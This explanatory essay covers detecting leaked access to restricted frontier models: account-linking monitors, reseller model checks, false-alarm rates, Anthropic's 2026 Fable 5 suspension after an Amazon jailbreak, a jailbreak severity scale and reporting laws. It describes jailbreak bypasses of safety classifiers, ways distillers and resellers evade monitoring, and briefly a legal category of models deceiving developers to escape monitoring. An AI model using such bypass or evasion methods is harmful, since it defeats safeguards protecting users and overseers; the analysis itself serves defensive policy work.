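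Monitoring for restricted work won't reveal a leak if the user avoids such work, as the Mythos Preview group reportedly did. Finding the leak then requires checking who is using the model or where they are using it from.

### Linking accounts

An attacker can split a harmful project among accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) that a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They built a monitor that scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group becomes suspicious enough, a language model reads the related requests together.

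The new monitor caught split attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt on several accounts. But its advantage shrank as Brown and colleagues added harmless traffic. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real service has far more.

Accounts can also give themselves away by their timing. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times at which each request arrives and its answer ends. Suppose a distiller's program runs eight workers that take turns using 40 accounts. Each worker waits for an answer before it sends another request, so at most eight accounts are ever busy, and the total stays strangely steady. Among 40 unrelated customers, the total would rise and fall much more.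 Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

R = variation in the number of requests in progress across the group ÷ sum of each account's own variation

Unrelated accounts give an R of about 1, and accounts that take turns give less.

The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of a network. Starting from a fifth of a network's accounts, Khilar ranked the rest within 20 minutes, with scores of 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of network. A score of 0.92 means a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen outsider 92% of the time. In three hours of real traffic from the AI service Chutes, the method also found two relays of 46 and 56 accounts, one only on a second pass.

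A provider can test a suspected link between accounts by delaying the end of some answers by a secret, random fraction of a second. If the next request from a different account is late only after those delays, the same program probably controls both accounts. But a company that spreads its work over several keys produces the same timing as a distiller. Distillers can also reorganise their accounts to hide the pattern, which slowed them by about 40% in some of Khilar's tests.

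Reading the requests is not conclusive either. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes such monitoring as "a filter, not a wall". A test of whether accounts changed topics together caught campaigns padded with ordinary questions in 50 to 96% of the weeks studied. But it could also flag a customer who uses ten accounts to compare models, and perhaps no test of this kind can identify a company that forwards its real customers' questions, as Moonshot did.

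### Which model is a reseller selling?

A reseller offering a restricted model, as in the June listing for Claude Oceanus, may be selling leaked access or committing fraud. The provider can check by buying some requests and testing which model answers them.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises by asking obscure factual questions at the edge of that model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even when it is wrong, while other models answer differently. The tester keeps the questions that the official model answers consistently, measures how often it still departs from its recorded answers, and puts the same questions to the reseller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its recorded answers 1.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for one reseller's "Sonnet 4.6".

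In trials with 16 models, the method detected all 155 swaps in which a model was replaced with one in the same price class or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. It flagged 7 of 28 resellers' endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests). Testing an endpoint advertised as serving GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, so a provider could check every prominent reseller each week.

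Resellers can make detection harder by using the advertised model for most requests, a practice *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, then counts the extreme cases. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one of the other three. When the endpoint served only the advertised model, at most 6.9% of tests raised a false alarm. The test needs the advertised model's weights, so only the provider could run it on Claude or GPT.

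Older tests may wrongly flag honest sellers more often. *Real Money, Fake Models* reports that 11 of 24 resellers' endpoints failed a test with a tool called LLMmap. When the researchers knew the true models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. Fang and colleagues got false alarms from it in 5 of 16 checks. The gap suggests that LLMmap's accuracy depends heavily on the set-up, and that the figure of 11 is uncertain.

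These tests are even more limited for access tiers, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model and should give the same answers to questions about obscure facts. To tell which one a reseller is selling, the tester has to send a task that only the restricted tier allows. Anthropic could then search its records for that request and find the account it came through, which no outside researcher can do.

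### Why most alerts are false

Leaks are rare, so even a very accurate alarm mostly flags innocent accounts. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are leaking. An alarm that detects 99% of the leaking accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 leaking accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

| | Leaking | Not leaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
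| Alerts | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,099 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts (9%) are real, and the other 1,000 are false alarms. Catching every attack would add just one more real alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share of alerts that are real to about 17%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate as a key measure of a monitor.

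The example's false-alarm rate is realistic. Khilar cites a provider's statement that its classifiers ban distillation accounts, often within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Confirmed attackers are also few. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over about a year.

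If the provider banned every flagged account, about ten innocent customers would lose their accounts for each real leak. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 of those bans, or about 3%. This figure doesn't show how often bans are mistaken, because some innocent users never appeal and some valid appeals may be rejected.

A second, independent check can remove most of the false alerts. If it confirms 99% of the real leaks and clears 99% of the innocent accounts, about 98 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. The two checks must use different evidence, such as timing and payment details, or they will tend to make the same mistakes.

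In a tier capped at 75 people, like Red Team Access, the same alarm would produce a false alert only about once in 13 rounds of checks. If leaks are as rare among the 75 as in the example, still only 9% of alerts will be real, but there will be few enough that someone can investigate each one by phoning the person concerned. The provider can even use a much more sensitive alarm, since a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only about four calls per round.

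### Keeping the data, and who may read it

Most of these methods compare requests over time, so someone has to store them. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models, including Fable, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each request separately may miss the pattern.

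The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers. It changed nothing for personal accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode zero data retention agreements and offered no way to opt out. A law firm or hospital may be unable to accept that because other rules limit who can see client or patient information.

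Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If a leak goes unnoticed for two months, most records from the first month will be gone.

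Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement within three months, after what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as pushback from businesses. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may temporarily use Fable without retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns that emerge over time.

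The exemption is meant to last until customers can use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. With EFS, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of the data for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send any alerts to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar aim, in August.

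EFS should work well against thieves because customers know things Anthropic doesn't, such as whether Marlow Bank's analyst was in Lisbon last Tuesday. It is weaker when the customer is the source of the leak. If Harrow Security knowingly lets outsiders use its Red Team Access, an alert sent to Harrow goes to the people responsible. Anthropic also hasn't explained how far its systems can compare data held by different customers, which is necessary to find a campaign spread across many companies.

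### Who found the known cases?

Outsiders revealed the two best-known cases of 2026. Bloomberg journalists reported the use of Mythos Preview, and Amazon researchers found the Fable 5 bypass. Anthropic says it found the year's large distillation campaigns itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also detected a spying operation in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets.

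These cases cannot show what share of leaks internal monitoring finds. A provider that closes a stolen account within an hour has little reason to announce it, while a journalist who learns of a leak will publish. The Amazon bypass is even less informative about monitoring, because researchers found it by looking for weaknesses, which providers invite them to do.

The two weeks of reported use in the Mythos Preview case are more worrying. Anthropic may have missed the activity, or may have had little visibility into the contractor's system where it took place. The campaigns Anthropic found involved thousands of accounts or attacks on many organisations, which are much easier to detect than a few people making websites.

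Bug bounties bring in some reports that monitoring cannot. On 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports, for researchers who find possible cyber jailbreaks. It covers weaknesses in Fable's safeguards but not borrowed accounts. Bloomberg's source told a reporter about the shared access. If a provider rewarded people for reporting shared or resold accounts and promised not to punish them, some of these tips might reach the provider first.

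## What happens once a leak is found?

A provider that finds a leak can do anything from cancelling one key to taking the whole model offline. A narrow response spares honest users, but it works only if the provider knows where the capability got out. The table lists the responses from narrowest to broadest.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves open | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Every copy of that key | A thief who can create new keys | The owner, whose programs stop until they get a new key |
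| Suspend an account | All requests from that account | New accounts, and any jailbreak the user found | An honest owner, and the customers of a company that depends on the account |
| Remove an organisation's grant | Restricted work by everyone there | Jailbreaks from the public tier | Vetted colleagues, who lose access in the middle of their work |
| Retrain a filter | One technique, on every account | New techniques, and borrowed accounts with a grant | Honest users whose requests resemble the technique |
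| Withdraw the model | All use of the provider's copy | Exploits and distilled models that already exist | Everyone who relies on the model |

Suppose a thief copies a credential from the program that sorts malware at Marlow Bank. Anthropic can revoke the credential within minutes, and the bank loses little. But a thief who controls the program's server can request another. Removing the bank's grant would stop them, but it would also take Defense Access away from 40 security analysts during a break-in, when they need it most. The bank would do better to disconnect the server.

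A jailbreak calls for a different response, because anyone who knows the technique can use it from a new account. The provider has to change the filter, which can take weeks, or withdraw the model in the meantime, and Anthropic did both in June 2026.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials in the Trump administration. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get the model to provide cybersecurity help that it was supposed to withhold. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

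It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received an export-control directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. This directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

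The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a company's internal tools and automated agents also send requests to a model. A foreign employee's request could therefore come through an American firm's account, just as Lee's came through Harrow Security's.

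The shutdown did not affect every Mythos model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco still had the older Mythos Preview a week later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, and the cloud marketplaces were to follow. It had been offline for nearly 19 days, after three days on sale.

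### Two accounts of the shutdown

In Anthropic's account, the government overreacted to a minor finding. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few simple flaws that were already known. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one.

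David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, blamed Amodei. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes his complaint that "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

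The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent those hours discussing a jailbreak and raised national security only at the end.

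The administration and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the June order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish about national security.

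The administration's best argument was that a technique that got minor flaws out of Fable 5 on Thursday might, with more work, have produced serious exploits a week later. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos, and one official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Anthropic thought this unlikely because getting slightly past the filter doesn't give access to everything it blocks. It reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

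Even so, the order was a poor fit for the problem. An American could use the bypass as easily as a foreigner could. Mythos 5's partners already had permission to do the blocked work, so taking the model from them did nothing to fix the bypass of Fable's filters. The order makes more sense as a response to the suspected China-linked access to Mythos, but the evidence for that is thin. Some coverage confused the two models, including a Washington Examiner report that described Amazon's finding as a jailbreak of Mythos 5.

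The suspension mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the bypass. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Businesses whose software automatically adopted the newest Claude model risked an interruption, and Greenberg Traurig warned that they might have to test a replacement or check their contracts before switching. European politicians cited the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American models. Such a move would weaken the US government's control, because it can restrict American companies' models much more easily than foreign ones.

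### What the bypass exposed

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tested whether other models could do the same work. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025. On these tasks, an outsider who used the bypass would have gained roughly 0% of the gap.

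These tests are good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained, because the comparison covered only the flaws in the report. Anthropic also gave no success rates, so the weaker models may have needed more attempts.

The bypass was still a small leak. Anthropic called it a borderline case in which the technique unlocked routine defensive work that the filter blocked only as a precaution. That description seems fair for the simple vulnerabilities but less so for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The company's 12 June statement described the demonstration as finding flaws and did not mention exploit code.

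Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to contain too little detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, and a different one may get through much more often.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is hard to avoid when a bypass resembles a normal request to repair code. Anthropic has not published the size of the increase, but even a small one would be noticeable. If the classifier wrongly blocked one more request in every 1,000, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would have about one extra request blocked each working week and answered by Opus 4.8 instead.

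The new classifier was not worth adding for its effect on attackers alone. It blocked help that attackers could get from a much weaker model, and it made Fable less useful to programmers. But Anthropic may have had little choice if it wanted the controls lifted. By late September, the public could use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do.

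### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Amodei argued for much of 12 June about how serious the bypass was, with no agreed standard for judging severity. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

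Anthropic published the draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in early July. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Free tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
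| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when no quick fix exists or the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

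Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a prompt that yields a simple database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The rating also depends on the date. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in popular logging software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then would have been rated severe. Anthropic explains that the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A provider therefore has to rate a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, and ratings soon go out of date.

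The most recent proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the forum wants to give jailbreaks a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope, and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three in Anthropic's draft. Governments have not agreed to act on either proposal, so an argument like the one in June could happen again.

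### Rating the Amazon bypass

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain and therefore rates CJS-0. That rating would hardly justify adding a new filter, let alone withdrawing two models.

The other three criteria look worse for Anthropic, although they don't affect the rating once the capability gain is zero. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was above zero. It also seems to have needed little skill, which would raise the score for ease of weaponisation. Discoverability could be scored low because Amazon reported the technique privately, or high because other people might easily have thought of something so simple.

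The rule is sensible, since a technique that gives users nothing beyond what free tools offer is harmless however easily it spreads. But it makes the rating depend on one comparison, and in June the company that would have suffered most from a high score ran that comparison itself. An outside body could repeat it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable's old and new safeguards that month, would be an obvious candidate.

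Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how quickly to act. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Anthropic has made it fairly easy to report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers who do so do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement. They may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay them, and its programme does not cover biology. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

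### When the leak is a borrowed account

The CJS scale works badly for a case like the one in April, when a Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The group had the restricted model itself, so capability gain and breadth would both score near the top. Ease of weaponisation would also score high, because the group needed no jailbreak. Only discoverability would score low, because getting in took a particular person's login and some leaked information. The total would probably be high or critical, even though the group reportedly used the model to make simple websites.

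The scale rates what a technique would let an attacker do. This makes sense for a jailbreak, which one person can post online for thousands to copy. A borrowed login usually reaches fewer people, and the provider can cancel it. Yet the April case would keep its high rating even after Anthropic had shut the group out, because of the rule against lowering a score.

Suppose two groups each borrow a Red Team Access login. Five hobbyists use theirs for two weeks to build websites. A criminal gang uses the other for one weekend and writes 12 exploits for hospital software. The two leaks would get the same rating, because both groups had the same capability and got it in the same way. Revoking the login and finding out how it spread would be enough to deal with the hobbyists' leak. The gang's exploits still work after the login is revoked, so the provider also has to warn the software's makers and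 the hospitals.

To tell these cases apart, a provider needs to know how many people used the account, for how long, what they asked for and which answers they kept. It also needs to know whether the same weakness exists elsewhere, for example at other contractors. Most of this information is in the provider's logs, and testing the model cannot supply it. The provider may keep those logs for only 30 days, and a contractor's own system may not have kept any.

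### Does the provider have to report it?

AI safety laws require companies to report some incidents, but they mostly do not cover an outsider's use of a restricted model if nobody took the weights or was harmed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows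 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

As reported, the April case fits none of these. The group sent requests to a model on someone else's servers and injured nobody. The Amazon bypass doesn't fit either. Even if a thief copied all of a model's weights, the first part of the definition would not apply until someone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 came much closer to covering borrowed accounts than the final law does. It counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, Anthropic might have had to report strangers using its most dangerous model, even if they only made websites. Later amendments brought the law's definitions close to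 California's, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have to report such use in New York either.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, leaves more room for argument. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. A regulator might call two weeks of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview a serious breach. Anthropic could reply that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as harm to people's health, property or fundamental rights, and that the group caused no such harm. Anthropic probably has the better argument, unless an investigation finds that the group did more than Bloomberg's source admitted.

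Anthropic has promised the US government more than these laws require. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic says it will investigate quickly, notify the relevant officials and give them its new safeguards to test. But Anthropic decides what is significant, and the promise does not extend to customers or rival companies. With a warning in April, rivals could have checked their own contractors' systems for the same weakness.

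## How much does a leak matter if other models can do the same?

A leak does harm only while it lets attackers do more than they could with the tools they already have. Once anyone can download a model that writes equally good exploits, Red Team Access is of little use to either a criminal with a stolen login or an honest bank with approval.

### A lead that lasts nine months

Suppose a restricted tier completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks. On launch day, the best tool available without vetting is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), which completes 25%. Newer open-weight models improve steadily until one completes 70% nine months later. Meanwhile, one outsider borrows an approved account and also completes 70%, and another finds a jailbreak and uses it to complete 43%.

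| Months since launch | Best free tool | Tier's lead | Borrowed account adds | Jailbreak adds | Jailbreak's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 45 points | 45 points | 18 points | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 30 points | 30 points | 3 points | 10% |
| 6 | 55% | 15 points | 15 points | Nothing | 0% |
| 9 | 70% | None | Nothing | Nothing | No gap left |

Approved defenders and people using leaked accounts both benefit from the gap between the restricted tier and other models. As that gap closes, the tier's value and the harm of a leaked account shrink together. The jailbreak becomes useless in less than four months. The borrowed account provides 100% of the gap until it closes, but the gap shrinks every month, so that percentage means little without the size of the gap.

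Duration matters too, and multiplying points by months gives a rough total. The leak adds about 22 point-months if the provider closes the borrowed account two weeks after launch, and would add about 200 if the account stayed open for all nine months. A leak that starts in month six and lasts until month nine adds about as much as the two-week leak at launch.

This total doesn't include the exploits themselves. An exploit that an outsider wrote in the first month keeps working until people install a fix, regardless of what the free tools can do by then. Restricted models can also regain their lead, because providers replace them with newer ones. Anthropic released three newer versions of Mythos in the seven months after Mythos Preview.

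### How far behind are the free tools?

The best evidence is in cybersecurity. In July 2026 AISI gave open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks, then looked for closed models (whose weights are private) that had done equally well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models' lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a similar comparison that month. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cyber scores. The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

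| Open-weight model | Weights released | Closed model it matched | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks; Opus 4.5 on long attacks | 4 to 7 months | AISI; CAISI also matched it to Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Mythos 5, on three simulated networks | About 5 months | AISI |

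A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model with a lead of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

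The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July, shows what such a lead can look like. The two institutes asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best US models managed to run arbitrary code on 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the best US models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

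The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests. The results therefore show what a thief could do with someone else's account, but not what an ordinary customer can do. For someone without approval, Kimi K3 may have been the better hacking tool, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the work.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because it thought the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic and compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview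 because both can build a complete exploit without help. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag is less alarming, because counting back from August puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

Biology has no equally direct measurements, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. On general ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Neither figure is strong evidence of skill in virology. The research exercise that Mowshowitz quotes is more relevant, though it compares two of Anthropic's own models. Its graders estimated that an outsider who could already use Opus 5.5 for such research would gain 6.6 working days from a leak of Mythos 5.2.

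### What defenders can do with the time

The main argument for tiers is that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. This strategy, called differential access, is meant to give defenders an active advantage as well as keep attackers out. For example, Anthropic offered Glasswing partners $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to Just Security. Differential access implies that a tier should loosen as free tools catch up, because the restriction then mostly hinders defenders.

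Glasswing's partners had less than five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. They found more than 10,000 flaws, but users are protected only once they install the fixes. Suppose a partner finds a flaw after one month, the software's maker takes 90 days to repair it, and a hospital takes another month to install the update. The hospital is then protected against that flaw just as the open-weight model is released. If any step takes longer, the model is released before the hospital has the fix.

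Publishing a security fix can put users at greater risk until they receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users. The model wrote working exploits for six recent releases, at about $1,000 of computing per release. These could have let an attacker steal files and saved passwords from a user who merely visited a malicious page. Shipping fixes faster would therefore make any head start more useful.

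In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the head start mattered so much. Lambert had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, since little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October made Lambert more nervous about this view, but Lambert did not abandon it.

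The calm month is weaker evidence than it looks because defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos for almost five months by the time attackers could download GLM-5.3. A leak in April would have reached attackers before defenders had done any of that work. Lambert's argument that the result would be "an acceleration" of existing risk rather than a new kind is still plausible, because an exploit is only one step in an attack.

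Tiers also help researchers who would otherwise have to wait for better filters. Without a restricted tier, a company whose biology filter is still crude, as Anthropic's was when Fable 5 launched, must either let dangerous requests through or keep its best model from every biologist until the filter improves. In biology this may be the stronger argument for tiers, because protection against a virus can't be sent out like a software update, and five months is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

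### The security experts' letter

The best-known objection came from security professionals, who asked the Trump administration in an open letter to lift the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The letter had nearly 80 signatories at first, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and more than 100 by 23 June. Its central claim, quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, was that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

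Many signatories already used other models for security audits. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order deprived defenders of the best tools while their adversaries caught up. AISI's July figures support their estimate of the lag. But an access tier is meant to provide months of delay, so a short lag does not make it pointless.

Whether Mythos was unique depends on the task. Alex Stamos, who led the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable's help with known flaws was easy to get from other models, including Kimi 2.7, but that only the Mythos models could turn such material into fully autonomous attacks. The July tests of Kimi K3 fit this distinction.

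By 23 June OpenAI had upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Mythos therefore soon had a rival, but that rival was restricted too, so it was not available to unvetted attackers either. To judge how much a leak matters, the leaked model should be compared with the tools outsiders can actually get.

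The letter is most persuasive as an argument against the order, because the order took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, which is the opposite of differential access. The letter is less persuasive as an argument for giving everyone Mythos, which the signatories did not ask for.

### Who gets left out

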